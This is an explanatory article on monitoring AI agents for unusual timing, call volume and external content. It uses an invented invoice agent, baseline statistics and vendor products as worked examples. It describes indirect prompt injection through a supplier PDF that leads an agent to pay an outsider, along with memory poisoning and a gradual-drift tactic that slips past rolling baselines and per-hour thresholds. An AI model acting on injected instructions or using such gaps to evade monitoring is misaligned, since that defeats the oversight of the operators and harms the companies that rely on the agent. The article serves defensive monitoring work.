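# Lowering trust in AI agents that behave unusually: timing, volume and external content as risk signals

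## What it means to lower trust in an agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a payment system, an email account, a file store or a web browser. Organisations give agents logins and permissions so that they can work with little supervision. Monitoring software can record what an agent does, compare it with the same agent's past activity, and lower trust in the agent when something looks wrong. Lowering trust means requiring a person to approve the next payment, removing one of the agent's permissions, or stopping its run (one execution of a task from start to finish).

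Software that lowers trust in an agent checks for activity at unusual hours, sudden rises in the volume of activity, and outside documents in the agent's input. The first two signals come from computer security, where engineers have compared users' activity with their past activity since 1980. The third matters because a language model takes its instructions as text, so a stranger can put instructions in a document the agent reads.

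### Identity, permissions and their limits

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines agents as systems that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. An agent takes in instructions, fetches further material based on them, processes the results, may act, and returns a response.

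*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens at a single tool call. The host program shows the model a list of tools. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, and the host executes it. The result then goes back into the model's input, where it may change what the model does next. For example, an email or invoice that the agent just fetched can affect its next payment.

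Before a payment system accepts a call, it has to settle two matters. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation establishes whether that caller may do this particular thing. An agent supports both with credentials, which come in several forms:

- A static API key is a long secret string. Whoever holds it can use it, and the receiving system cannot distinguish the intended agent from a thief.
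- An OAuth token carries permission that a user has delegated, divided into scopes such as "send email".
- A workload identity is a cryptographic document that identifies one running process. Under the SPIFFE standard it can expire within minutes.

According to industry figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. Sharing keys weakens monitoring as well as access control, because nobody can tell which agent made a call if the log shows only the common key. In a post drawn from public comments on the concept paper, NIST said that many of these weaknesses have been problems in identity management for decades.

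Even a perfect credential can't guarantee what an agent will do next. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity, which shows that a trusted process is running, authenticates "the container and not the content." The same model can also produce different outputs from identical inputs. The lack of a guarantee matters less for an ordinary service account, the login that a conventional program uses, because the program does roughly what its developer wrote. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies two ways an agent is harder to control than a service account: the agent chooses its actions at runtime based on inputs its developer never saw, and it can delegate work to other agents.

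Permissions are too coarse to close the gap. Permission to send email, for example, does not specify the task, the recipient or the content. An outsider who can influence an agent's input may get it to use its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf, a failure that security researchers call the confused deputy. With AI agents, this usually happens through indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in external content to make the agent act against its user's wishes. External content is text, files or tool results that neither the operator nor the authorised user wrote.

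Better credentials help against theft. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends narrowly scoped, time-limited credentials, which cloud platforms bind to a trusted runtime environment so that a thief cannot use them elsewhere. But an injected instruction reaches the agent inside that environment, so the resulting calls come from the right process with the right credential.

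Surapani and colleagues conclude that systems should decide authorisation afresh at every tool call and treat the model's output as an input to that decision. Behavioural monitoring can supply further evidence at the same point. Their list of reasons for revoking an agent's identity includes abnormal call patterns, alongside leaked credentials, detected injections and changes to the prompt or model. Booth and colleagues likewise propose to track where an agent's prompts and data came from, so that the record can inform decisions about risk. This work is at an early stage: NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the web page of the NIST centre that runs the project, lists it as still soliciting comments. (The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper had "AI".)

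### From a recorded event to a response

In an invented example, a company's invoice agent works on weekdays from 06:00 to 20:00. It averages 40 calls an hour to the payment system, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 10, and reads supplier PDFs in 98% of its runs. One night at 02:10, it reads a PDF and makes 90 calls to the payment system in an hour. Its credential is valid, and each call is within its permissions.

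These habits form the agent's baseline, a statistical description of its normal behavior that the monitoring software builds from past activity. An anomaly is activity that is improbable under the baseline, whether or not it does any harm. Several steps come between the raw log and any action against the agent.

| Step | Meaning | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded event | An entry in a log: which agent did what, and when | A payment-system call under the agent's identity at 02:10 |
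| Signal | One measured fact that may raise or lower suspicion | The hour, the 90 calls, the PDF in the input |
| Weight | How far one signal moves the overall score | How much the odd hour counts beside the high volume |
| Risk score | A number for how suspicious one request or run is | One figure for that night's run |
| Trust score | A running number or level for how much the company relies on the agent | The agent's standing after that night, carried into its next run |
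| Response | What the software or its operators do | Allow the calls, ask for approval, or suspend the agent |

A trust score carries over between runs, whereas a risk score applies to a single request or run and can reset for the next. Unusual behavior one night may therefore still restrict the agent a week later, when it is behaving normally. Some designs have no trust score and act on each risk score as it comes. That is simpler, but a series of mildly odd runs then has no cumulative effect.

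An error early in the chain affects the later steps. If three agents share one API key, the log may attribute another agent's calls to the invoice agent, and careful weighting will not correct this. The choice of signals matters just as much. A record showing that staff had queued 300 invoices for the night would lower suspicion, but only if the monitoring software has access to the queue.

Rarity and danger need separate treatment. This agent reads a supplier PDF in almost every run, so another one is not unusual, but it is still external content and could carry an injected instruction. The time, 02:10, is far outside the agent's habits, but the time of day cannot itself make the agent misbehave. A system that scored only what was unusual would miss the PDF, while one that treated every PDF as suspect would raise an alarm in 98% of runs.

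### Anomaly detection and misuse detection

Security engineers have two basic ways of finding trouble in a log. In anomaly detection they describe normal activity and flag whatever departs from it. In misuse detection they describe known attacks and search for matches, treating everything else as normal.

For the invoice agent, misuse detection might search each PDF for wording that attackers have used before, or compare payees with a list of fraudulent accounts. A match is informative, and an analyst can see at once what triggered the alert. But an attacker who uses new wording and a new account gets past both checks. Anomaly detection needs no prior example of the attack. It would flag the 90 calls at 02:10 however the attacker phrased the instruction, but it would be just as likely to flag legitimate overtime at night.

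The anomaly approach goes back to James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a study for a customer who wanted to make its computers' audit records more useful for security. The report began with the problem that a computer cannot distinguish an intruder who has the right user name and password from the legitimate user. Agents now pose the same problem. But the intruder's activity adds to the real user's, and the report named four ways this extra activity might show: use outside normal hours, abnormal frequency, abnormal volume of data, and abnormal patterns of reference to programs or data. The list includes timing and volume but not hostile instructions in a document.

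To illustrate a test for unusual hours, James P. Anderson Co. compared five users' hourly logons on two days about 20 days apart. For each user, it squared the difference for each hour and added up the squares. The scores were 0, 8, 107, 11 and 41, so the third and fifth users would stand out. A prototype compared each session with fixed limits and with the history of similar sessions, then produced an exception report for a security officer.

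The report acknowledged weaknesses in the method. If a user logs on at any hour of any day, no login time will look abnormal. An authorised employee who takes two extra records will escape notice, because no statistical test can detect so small a change. The report also expected nearly all exceptional use to be benign, and noted that an abnormal reading shows only a statistical difference from past use. It therefore advised waiting to see whether symptoms recur, since those that don't probably mean little and those that continue deserve a conventional investigation. This advice suited a daily report on human users, but it suits a payment agent less well, since 90 calls can go through before anyone sees whether the pattern recurs.

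Dorothy Denning gave the approach its general form in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, published as a conference paper in 1986 and a journal article in 1987. Her model does not depend on a particular machine, weakness or type of intrusion. The system keeps historical profiles of users, matches each new audit record with the appropriate profile, updates the profile where necessary and reports any anomalies. With agents in place of users, this is close to the first half of the chain above. According to the textbook chapter *A Historical Perspective*, the field widely regards her paper as its seminal work.

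Engineers soon combined the two methods. According to the same chapter, in 1985 the US Navy funded the first prototype of IDES, an intrusion-detection system at the research institute SRI, and IDES was the first to use statistical and rule-based techniques in one application. An agent's operator can do the same, using rules for known attacks and a baseline for the rest.

### Four causes of one anomaly

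A log entry can show that an agent behaved unusually, but it seldom identifies the cause. Vaccaro, in *Detection of Anomalous Computer Session Activity*, an account of work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, wrote that an event out of line with routine operation may indicate an intruder, a serious human error or malice by a legitimate user. This list needs some revision for agents. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, a proposed design for agents that work across organisations, lists stolen certificates, prompt injection, model replacement and tampering with the agent's own instructions among the threats. For the invoice agent there are four possible causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

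If the agent's **credential has been stolen**, someone else is making the calls under its name, like the intruder of 1980. The remedy is to revoke the credential and issue a new one. Theft becomes the more likely explanation if the real agent is idle while calls arrive in its name, or if the calls come from an unfamiliar machine.

If the cause is **an injected instruction**, the real agent is making the calls with its own credential because of something it has read. Replacing the credential doesn't help, because if the PDF is still in the queue, the agent will read it again and may make the same calls. The operator has to isolate the PDF and check what the agent did after reading it.

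Unusual behaviour may come from **a fault in the agent** rather than an attack. The agent may have misread a reply from the payment system and kept submitting the same invoice, or an update to its model or prompt may have changed its behaviour. The operator then needs to stop the run and correct the software. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) would require that other parties can check which model and prompt are actually running, since behaviour depends on both. This check can expose an unapproved change, but not a mistake by the approved version.

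Unusual behavior may reflect **a legitimate change of work**, such as when the company has changed its hours, taken on a large supplier or fallen behind. The agent is doing what its operator wants, but the baseline is out of date. An alert or block is then a false positive, and the remedy is to let the work continue and revise the baseline.

James P. Anderson Co. proposed a rough way to tell outsiders from insiders. An intruder using another person's account would tend to use it at unusual times, while an authorised user misusing legitimate access would tend to use an unusual amount of computer time or data. The company conceded that the two might look alike at first. An injected agent is more like the authorised user, because it has real authority and misuses it. But the invoice agent is unusual in both time and volume, so the rule can't classify it.

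Suppose the operator has ruled out theft and a fault, because the credential never left its proper environment, the approved model and prompt are running, and the software is working correctly. Two explanations remain. The agent may be working overnight through a backlog of invoices that the accounts staff left at the end of the quarter. Or it may have mistaken an instruction in the PDF for part of its task, and be moving money to someone who should not have it. In either case, the calls come at the same hour and in the same number, and the input contains the same kind of document.

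To tell whether the agent is healthy or compromised by prompt injection, the operator has to find out whether staff approved those invoices, who the payees are, and what the PDF contains. Meanwhile, the agent is making three calls every two minutes. Suspending a healthy agent delays payments to suppliers, but if the agent is compromised and keeps running, each further call may be a payment that the company cannot recover.

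## How an agent's normal behaviour is established

The invoice agent's baseline of working hours, hourly calls and PDF reading depends on choices the company made when it set up the monitoring. The company had to decide whose past activity to include, which features (measurable properties of that activity) to record, how far back to look, and how much weight to give older records. With other choices, the night's work might have looked ordinary, or the software might have had nothing to compare it with.

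### Whose history counts

The obvious baseline for an agent is its own history. *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, part of Amazon Web Services' customer guidance, recommends a separate baseline for each agent. A coding agent and an agent that answers questions from documents behave so differently that one threshold for both will produce either false alarms or missed detections.

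A company can also compare an agent with others that do the same job. *ProvAgent* (2026) investigates alerts about parts of a computer system rather than about AI agents, but it uses a similar method. It compares each suspicious item with harmless peers of the same type and with the most similar item on record. Under its instructions, a mismatch is not enough, and the differing behaviour must itself look suspicious. The same caution applies to agents, because an invoice agent that serves a Tokyo office will work through the London night while doing the same job as one that serves London.

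An owner-level baseline combines the activity of all the agents that one person or department runs. It can expose a thief who spreads the work over ten agents so that none of them looks unusually active. But it's a poor guide to which systems any one agent should use because, according to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, an agent may use systems that the person who assigned the task never uses directly.

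The narrowest baseline covers one agent's use of one resource, such as a single database or supplier account. It can show that an agent has never opened the payroll system before, even if its total activity is normal. However, it leaves little data for each resource. At 40 calls an hour for 14 hours a day, the invoice agent makes 11,200 calls in four working weeks. Spread over 400 suppliers, that is 28 calls each, too few to reliably estimate the hour at which the agent normally pays a given supplier.

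### What the software records

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends recording how many reasoning steps an agent takes, how often it picks each tool, how often it hands work to a person, and how often it finishes the task. The AWS security guidance adds measures that depend on the agent's job. These might be the number of emails a customer-support agent sends and how often it retrieves records across customers, or the code a coding agent submits and the commands it runs.

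The choice of features determines which anomalies the software can find. If it counts payments but does not record payees, 40 payments to a fraudster look the same as 40 payments to suppliers. Recording the order of an agent's actions can reveal more anomalies.

*TraceAegis* (2025), a detection system for agents, assumes that a company may have no access to an agent's prompts or internal reasoning. It therefore uses only the tool calls that pass through a network gateway, including their inputs, outputs and order. For the invoice agent, these records would include payees and amounts, which matter most, but might leave out the text that led the agent to pay them.

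### How far back the history goes

AWS's operations guidance suggests collecting two to four weeks of data to establish a baseline, then updating it over a rolling window, which drops the oldest records as new ones arrive. It recommends weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or longer windows for stable ones. AWS offers no test results to support these rules of thumb. A four-week window often contains no quarter-end, so the invoice agent's quarterly backlog could look new every time.

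Software can also gradually give old records less weight instead of dropping them on a fixed date. In exponential weighting, a record that is *a* days old counts 2^(−a/h) times as much as a new one, where *h* is the half-life in days. With a half-life of 14 days, a record from four weeks ago counts a quarter as much as today's. The weights of all past days add up to at most about 21 full days, however long the agent has been running. A shorter half-life makes the baseline adapt faster but bases each estimate on less data.

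Neither method works well for **a task that an agent performs once a year**. Suppose that every January the invoice agent reads all the supplier records to prepare tax statements, which looks much like someone copying the supplier database. A four-week window excludes last January's run. With a 14-day half-life, that run has a weight of about one in 70 million. A half-life of 180 days would raise the weight to about a quarter, but working hours that the company abandoned in spring would then still affect the baseline in autumn. Even a full year of history holds only one example, which is too few to estimate a normal range.

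Better evidence for a yearly task comes from outside the log, such as a schedule or an approved request that names the date, the task and the databases. The software can then treat the January run as normal and still raise an alert if the agent starts making payments during it.

Long gaps between runs are common. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports on a 12-week study by the security vendor Arrakis Security of thousands of its customers' agents. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. Some agents run monthly or quarterly, so a gap doesn't prove that a company has abandoned an agent. But about a quarter of the dormant agents would start in response to an unsigned web request from outside the organisation. An agent that runs after ten months may therefore be doing its yearly job, or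 may have been started by an outsider who found its address.

Some attacks also outlast a short window. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes a malicious document that corrupts an agent's long-term memory and influences an unrelated session weeks later, with no detectable anomaly at either point. A longer window alone would not catch this, because the software would also have to connect the two sessions. Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for such attacks, so operators have little evidence on how far back their records should go.

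### Agents with no history

A new agent has no baseline, which engineers call the cold start problem. AWS warns that anomaly detection without a baseline produces too many false positives or misses real problems, but under its advice a new agent would work for two to four weeks before it had one.

One remedy is to borrow from the agent's class. Statisticians call the method shrinkage, and in its simplest form the estimate is

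(n × the agent's own average + k × the class average) / (n + k),

where *n* is the number of days of the agent's own history and *k* is the number of days that the operator thinks the class average is worth. Suppose a new invoice agent averages 40 calls an hour, others in its class average 60, and *k* is 10. After five days the estimate is about 53 calls an hour. After 40 days it is 44, and the class hardly matters any more.

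Operators can also build a history of an agent's behaviour before it starts work. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes running an agent repeatedly through test scenarios to measure how much its behaviour varies when nothing is wrong. Later behaviour outside that range would count as drift. The range is only as reliable as the scenarios, which will not cover everything that suppliers send.

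An agent that exists for 30 seconds never builds up enough history for a baseline of its own. Help Net Security cites a software company's security chief, who uses this example to show why short-lived agents are hard to audit. A security team may see the network traffic and still be unable to tell which agent produced it, especially if another process created the agent for a single job. A baseline for the whole class of agents can work well instead. If the company starts 500 such agents a day from one template, it has 500 runs to learn from by evening. This works only if the log records each agent's template and parent process. The check must also be fast, since an analysis that begins after the agent has finished can protect only later runs.

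### Upgrades and other changes

A baseline can go out of date, which engineers call drift. AWS's operations guidance separates three kinds because they have different remedies. In data drift, the inputs change, such as when suppliers start sending scanned invoices. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and outputs changes, such as when the company starts requiring two approvals for an invoice that used to need one. In performance drift, the quality of the agent's output declines.

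The agent itself can change too. AWS notes in a security blog post that model updates, revised prompts and new tools may each introduce new failures. An agent's tools can also change without any action by its operator. *MCPShield* (2026), which monitors the servers that supply tools to agents, compares a server's baseline period with a recent one and has a language model rate the difference from 1 to 5. The model's instructions state that new web domains or a different number of tools can be benign.

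An upgrade can change an agent's normal behaviour overnight. If the invoice agent gets a new model that checks every invoice against its purchase order, its calls might rise from 40 an hour to 70. That is three standard deviations above the old average, so the software may raise alarms all day. A four-week rolling average would take four weeks to catch up completely. Deleting the old baseline would silence the alarms, but it would also return the agent to cold start just when a fault in the new version is most likely.

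The company can avoid most of this by running last week's invoices through the new version in a test environment and starting a new baseline from the results. It should keep the parts of the old baseline that the upgrade gives no reason to change, such as payees, working hours and databases. Payments to unfamiliar accounts would then still count as unusual, even though more calls per invoice are expected. AWS also recommends showing anomalies and software changes on the same dashboard, which helps an analyst find the cause, although an anomaly and an upgrade on the same night may be unrelated.

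### Misbehaviour in the learning period

Software that learns from past activity treats all of it as normal, including any attack already under way, a problem called contamination. Suppose someone had compromised the invoice agent early, so that 5% of the hours in its learning period ran at about 90 calls and the rest at about 40. The average would rise to 42.5 and the standard deviation from 10 to nearly 15, so another 90-call hour would be 3.2 standard deviations above the average instead of 5. It helps to use the median instead of the average, because a few extreme hours barely move it, and to leave disputed runs out of the baseline until someone has reviewed them.

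With a rolling window, abnormal behaviour can continue to contaminate the baseline after the learning period. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a study of security-log monitoring, warns that statistical baselines may lose sensitivity when abnormal behaviour persists, because the baseline absorbs it. For example, an attacker might raise the invoice agent's rate by one call an hour each working day. The average of the previous 20 working days would be 10.5 calls an hour below the current rate, a gap of about one standard deviation, so no single day would stand out. After 50 working days the agent would be making 90 calls an hour.

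A fixed baseline can expose gradual changes in an agent's behaviour. *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a baseline that is recorded when the operator first authorises the agent and never updated. In one simulation of 300 steps, low-risk tools fell from 72% of the agent's actions in the first 50 steps to 26% in the last 50. Every action was within the rules, so a check of individual actions found no violations. Fernandez's deviation score, which is based on the mix of tools, their riskiness and how far the agent delegates work, rose from 0.154 to 0.217.

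In the experiments, the method detected drift between 9 and 258 steps after the drift began. For an agent that makes 40 calls an hour, 258 steps is more than six hours of work. The preprint has a single author, and its results come from simulations and two small agent pipelines, one of which chose its tools deterministically. It therefore shows that a fixed record can reveal slow change, but gives little evidence about how many false alarms a real model's variation would cause.

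AWS advises against relying on a frozen baseline because legitimate changes will eventually make every day look anomalous. Elsewhere, it calls for "living baselines" that adapt as agents evolve. A company can keep both a rolling baseline, to detect sudden changes, and a fixed one, to show how far the agent has moved since someone last approved its behaviour. If behaviour looks normal against one baseline but not the other, a person should review the change before the software accepts it as normal.

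### Are agents easier to baseline than people?

An agent's normal behaviour may be easier to establish than a person's because many agents do one narrow job over and over, and none take holidays, fall ill or get promoted. Their tool calls also leave records, unlike a person's reasoning and conversations. An operator can run an agent through the same task a thousand times to see how much its behaviour varies, which an employer can't do with a person. People's behaviour can also be irregular. A healthcare security leader told Help Net Security that some authorised users log in several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year.

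Those who think normal behaviour is harder to establish for agents than for people point out that most people are regular. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an article by the field security chief of the vendor Exabeam, argues that employees mostly keep predictable hours, locations and applications. An agent may legitimately work at 3 am, contact dozens of services within seconds, and choose its own way to complete a task. Odd hours and high volume, two classic warning signs, are therefore much less useful if the software judges agents by human standards. An agent's outputs also vary, it may not exist long enough to build up a history, and a general-purpose assistant may get a completely different task the next day.

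The two sides are largely describing different agents. The invoice agent should be easier to baseline than most employees, while an assistant that accepts any request from anyone in the company will be harder. Even that assistant may be predictable in some respects, such as never needing the payroll system. Testing each feature is a better guide than a general view about agents and people. A company can build a baseline from three weeks of activity and count how many legitimate runs in the fourth week that baseline would have flagged.

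### What deployed products measure

Microsoft sells agent monitoring as part of Entra ID Protection, its service for detecting compromised accounts. As of May 2026 the service had six detections for agents.

| Detection | What triggers it | Compares the agent with its own past? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent targets resources it does not usually access | Yes |
| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual | Yes |
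| Failed access attempt | The agent tries and fails to reach resources it has no authorisation for | No |
| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in on behalf of a user with a risk flag | No |
| Confirmed compromised | An administrator marks the agent as compromised | No |
| Microsoft Entra threat intelligence | The activity fits attack patterns known to Microsoft | No |

By these descriptions, only unfamiliar resource access and the sign-in spike depend on a behavioural baseline. The list has no detection for unusual hours or for external content in an agent's input. The volume measure counts sign-ins rather than tool calls, so the invoice agent's count would look normal if it signed in once and then made 90 payment calls.

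All six detections ran offline. According to Microsoft's FAQ, a real-time model decides during a sign-in using limited information, while an offline model uses further data once the sign-in is complete. An offline detection can lead to the agent being blocked later, and an administrator can review the finding, but it comes too late to stop the sign-in that triggered it.

Google's service also works after the event, using three layers of analysis described in Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*. The first uses fast statistical and machine-learning models to flag unusual sessions. The second examines those sessions and gives a verdict with a plain-language explanation, and the third looks at individual tool calls and the history of their parameters. This saves money because the expensive analysis covers only flagged sessions, but an attack that resembles ordinary activity may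 go unflagged and never reach that analysis. The service looks for tool misuse, abuse of privileges, failures that spread between agents, agents that abandon their role, and runaway use of resources.

To use Google's service, customers must ask for access, run the agent on Google's platform, and record the contents of its prompts and responses. Google can enrol an agent only after the agent has produced activity data, so the service can't cover an agent's first run.

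AWS advises customers to combine several products to monitor agents. CloudWatch, its monitoring service, learns the expected range for each measure and raises an alarm when a value falls outside it. GuardDuty, its threat-detection service, looks for unusual calls by each role, which is a set of permissions that a program takes on. Two agents that share a role therefore share a history in GuardDuty, much like agents that share an API key. AWS recommends investigating performance anomalies automatically, having people review behavioural ones, and immediately escalating anything relevant to security.

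### How well companies think they do it

In November 2026 the security company Abnormal AI published a survey of 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. The company reported that 46% called themselves "not at all effective" at establishing what normal behaviour looks like for AI agents. According to Help Net Security, about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective. Geller (2026) also gives the 46% figure in *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*, but IT Brew reports that 43.6% had difficulty defining normal agent behaviour.

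IT Brew reports that 87% of respondents described behavioural baselining as mostly or comprehensively in operation at their organisations. But Help Net Security reports that 76.2% kept baselines for user sign-ins and only about half did so for AI agents. Patricia Titus, Abnormal AI's field security chief, told IT Brew that many companies lack a good inventory of their agents and have not settled who is responsible for them. That would explain much of the difficulty, since companies can't baseline agents they don't know they have.

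About 72% of respondents said their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people. This is only weak evidence that an agent's normal behaviour is easier to establish than a person's, because non-human identities include backup programs and other conventional software that follows fixed instructions.

Abnormal AI, which published the survey, has a commercial interest in these results. Its *News & Press* page lists the survey alongside announcements of its own products for monitoring agents, and 43% of respondents named agents as their largest planned investment in behavioural monitoring over the next two years. Respondents also rated their own effectiveness, and the survey did not test whether the baselines of those who felt effective could detect an attack.

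Just over half of the survey's respondents said their organisations typically need at least four hours from detecting a behavioural anomaly to finishing the investigation and repair. The question covered all behavioural anomalies, including those that don't involve agents. At its night-time rate, the invoice agent would make 360 calls to the payment system in four hours.

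## Unusual timing and volume spikes

The invoice agent's night run began at 02:10, an hour at which the agent had never worked, and made 90 calls in an hour instead of its baseline of about 40. Software can score each of these differences in several ways, and depending on the method, it may raise an alarm after the first call, after an hour, or never.

### Timing signals

Monitoring software can measure the hour and weekday of an action, the time since the previous action, and how long the agent was inactive before it resumed.

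To score the hour of an agent's activity, the software sorts past activity into 24 hourly bins and calculates the share *p* in each. New activity in a bin scores −log₂ *p*. This score is called surprisal and is measured in bits, with each extra bit meaning that the activity was half as likely. In four working weeks, the invoice agent was active for 280 hours, 20 in each of the 14 bins from 06:00 to 20:00 and none in the other ten. An empty bin would give an infinite score, so a common fix is to add one imaginary observation to every bin. The share for 02:00 is then 1/304, which scores 8.2 bits, while a normal working hour has a share of 21/304 and scores 3.9.

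The score also depends on what the software counts. If it counts calls instead of active hours, it has 11,200 past observations, and a call at 02:00 scores 13.5 bits. It is better to score the run once than to add up the scores of all 90 night calls, because the calls are not independent. Once the agent has started work at 02:10, another call at 02:11 is no surprise, so the total of more than 1,200 bits would be meaningless.

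An hour-of-day score would miss a run at 10:00 on a Saturday. The software could use 168 bins, one for each hour of the week, but four weeks of history would give each bin at most four active hours. Two sets of 24 bins, one for weekdays and one for weekends, need much less data.

The way software handles time can also make normal activity look unusual. If it treats hours as ordinary numbers, an agent that starts work at 23:30 and 00:30 has an average start time of noon. And if a London company keeps its logs in Coordinated Universal Time, an agent that starts at 06:00 local time will appear to start at 05:00 once the clocks go forward. A baseline from the winter would produce an anomaly every morning.

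A single short gap between actions is weak evidence of unusual behavior. The invoice agent's average gap is 90 seconds on a normal day and 40 seconds on the night in question. If calls came at random at an average rate λ, the probability of a gap shorter than *t* would be 1 − e^(−λt), so about 36% of the gaps on a normal day would be under 40 seconds. A long series of short gaps is significant, but the hourly count already captures it.

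Very short or regular gaps between calls can add information about how the calls were made. A language model needs time to generate its next step, so calls a few milliseconds apart suggest that the agent sent them in parallel or that an ordinary script is using the agent's credential. Gaps of exactly 60 seconds suggest that a timer is triggering the calls.

The random-arrival formula doesn't work for long silences unless the software leaves out the hours when the agent is normally off. At 40 calls an hour, the formula puts the probability of a ten-hour silence at e^(−400), yet the invoice agent is silent for ten hours every weeknight. Comparing each silence with earlier ones is simpler. This agent also stops for 58 hours every weekend, so only a longer silence would be unusual. A restart after months of silence is a good reason to check what started the agent.

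### Volume signals

An attack may raise one measure of volume and leave the others unchanged.

| Measure | What a rise may indicate | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | More work, a loop, or someone else using the credential | One call that exports a whole database |
| Sign-ins | An attacker using automation, which is why Microsoft looks for spikes | Any number of calls after a single sign-in |
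| Records read | Copying of customer or supplier data | A few valuable records |
| Bytes sent | Data leaving the organisation | A password, which is only a few bytes long |
| Tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) | Long documents or extended reasoning | A short instruction that causes a large payment |
| Agents spawned | Work divided among helper agents | One agent that does everything itself |

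A count of calls is easier to interpret alongside the amount of work the agent had to do. Suppose the invoice agent normally handles 16 invoices an hour and makes an average of 2.5 payment-system calls for each. Ninety calls would then correspond to 36 invoices. If the log shows 36 different invoices, the agent is making its usual number of calls per invoice but handling more invoices, whereas 90 calls for a single invoice mean that something is repeating.

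Adding up calls across agents can reveal a rise too small to stand out in any single agent. Suppose ten invoice agents each average 40 calls an hour, with a standard deviation of 10, and all rise to 50. Each is only one standard deviation above its average. Together they make 500 calls instead of 400. If their counts normally vary independently, the total has a standard deviation of 10 × √10, or about 32, so it is about 3.2 standard deviations above normal. This advantage disappears if the agents always get busy at the same time, as they might at the end of a month. The total then has a standard deviation of 100, so an extra 100 calls is again only one standard deviation.

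### Scoring a single hour

The simplest volume score is the z-score, the number of standard deviations between an observation and the average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

For the night run, *x* is 90, the average μ is 40 and the standard deviation σ is 10, so z is 5. A common rule, often called three sigma, raises an alarm when a value is more than three standard deviations above the average, which for this agent means more than 70 calls an hour.

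The median-based version is less sensitive to extreme hours in the history. It uses the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of past observations from their own median:

robust z = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

The constant 0.6745 makes the robust score match the ordinary z-score when the data follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). With the contaminated learning period described earlier, another 90-call hour would have a robust score of about 4.6, compared with an ordinary score of 3.2.

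The robust version can fail for agents with very regular call volumes. If an agent makes exactly 12 calls in more than half of its hours, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. The operator has to set a minimum MAD, and that minimum determines how large a change must be to raise an alarm. The ordinary z-score has the same problem at 02:00, when the invoice agent has never made a call. One solution is to compare the night's 90 calls with the agent's hourly volume during normal working hours and use the timing score to account for the unusual hour.

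Turning a z-score into a probability requires a model of how counts vary. The Poisson distribution describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate λ:

P(X = k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

The variance of a Poisson distribution, the square of its standard deviation, always equals its average. The invoice agent averages 40 calls an hour, so its variance would be 40, but the observed standard deviation is 10, which gives a variance of 100. Calls vary more than the Poisson model allows because they come in bunches. If invoices arrive at random at an average of 16 an hour, and half need two calls and half need three, the variance of the hourly call count is 16 × (4 + 9)/2, or 104, which is enough to account for the observed figure.

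The negative binomial distribution has a second parameter, *r*, for the extra variation:

variance = μ + μ²/r

If μ is 40 and the variance is 100, *r* is about 27. The three models give very different probabilities of 90 or more calls in an hour.

| Model | Probability | Expected frequency, at 70 working hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson, average 40 | 1 in 130 billion | Once in 35 million years |
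| Normal, average 40 and variance 100 | 1 in 3.5 million | Once in 960 years |
| Negative binomial, average 40 and variance 100 | 1 in 26,000 | Once in 7 years |

The Poisson model makes the night look five million times rarer than the negative binomial does. Under the negative binomial, one agent would produce such an event about once in 7 years, so a company with 1,000 similar agents would expect one about every two and a half days without any attack. Even this estimate is uncertain, because 280 hours of history are too few to confirm a probability of 1 in 26,000. The data show only that the agent had no such hour in four weeks of history. These probabilities are useful for deciding which hours to examine first, but they don't measure the chance that an agent is healthy.

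The agent's workload may also follow a daily pattern. If it normally makes 60 calls an hour at 09:00 and 20 at 19:00, then 60 calls at 19:00 is unusual, but a comparison with a single average for the whole day would treat it the same as 60 at 09:00. A separate average for each hour of the day solves this but again needs more history.

### How quickly a spike shows

Software that counts calls over a full hour gets the total too late to stop any of them. Counting by clock hour also splits the night's first hour in two, with 75 calls before 03:00 and 15 after. The z-score for the first part is 3.5 instead of 5. A sliding window, which always covers the latest 60 minutes, avoids the split.

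Shorter windows give earlier but noisier warnings. In ten minutes the invoice agent would normally make about 7 calls, with a standard deviation of about 4, assuming each ten-minute period varies independently. At the night rate it makes 15, for a z-score of only 2. The score grows with the square root of the elapsed time, so it passes 3 after about 22 minutes. By then the agent has made over 30 calls to the payment system. The timing score, however, reaches its full value with the first call at 02:10.

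Activity at an unusual hour can let the software act before much has happened, but it reveals little about what is happening. Volume provides stronger statistical evidence only as the possible damage grows. If an agent can move money, the operator may reasonably hold the first out-of-hours payment for approval rather than wait for a spike.

### Slow rises

A rule applied to each hour separately is poor at detecting modest but lasting changes. Suppose the invoice agent makes a steady 55 calls an hour, 15 more than usual. That is 1.5 standard deviations above average, so the three-sigma rule does not flag it, although the extra calls add up to 210 over a 14-hour day.

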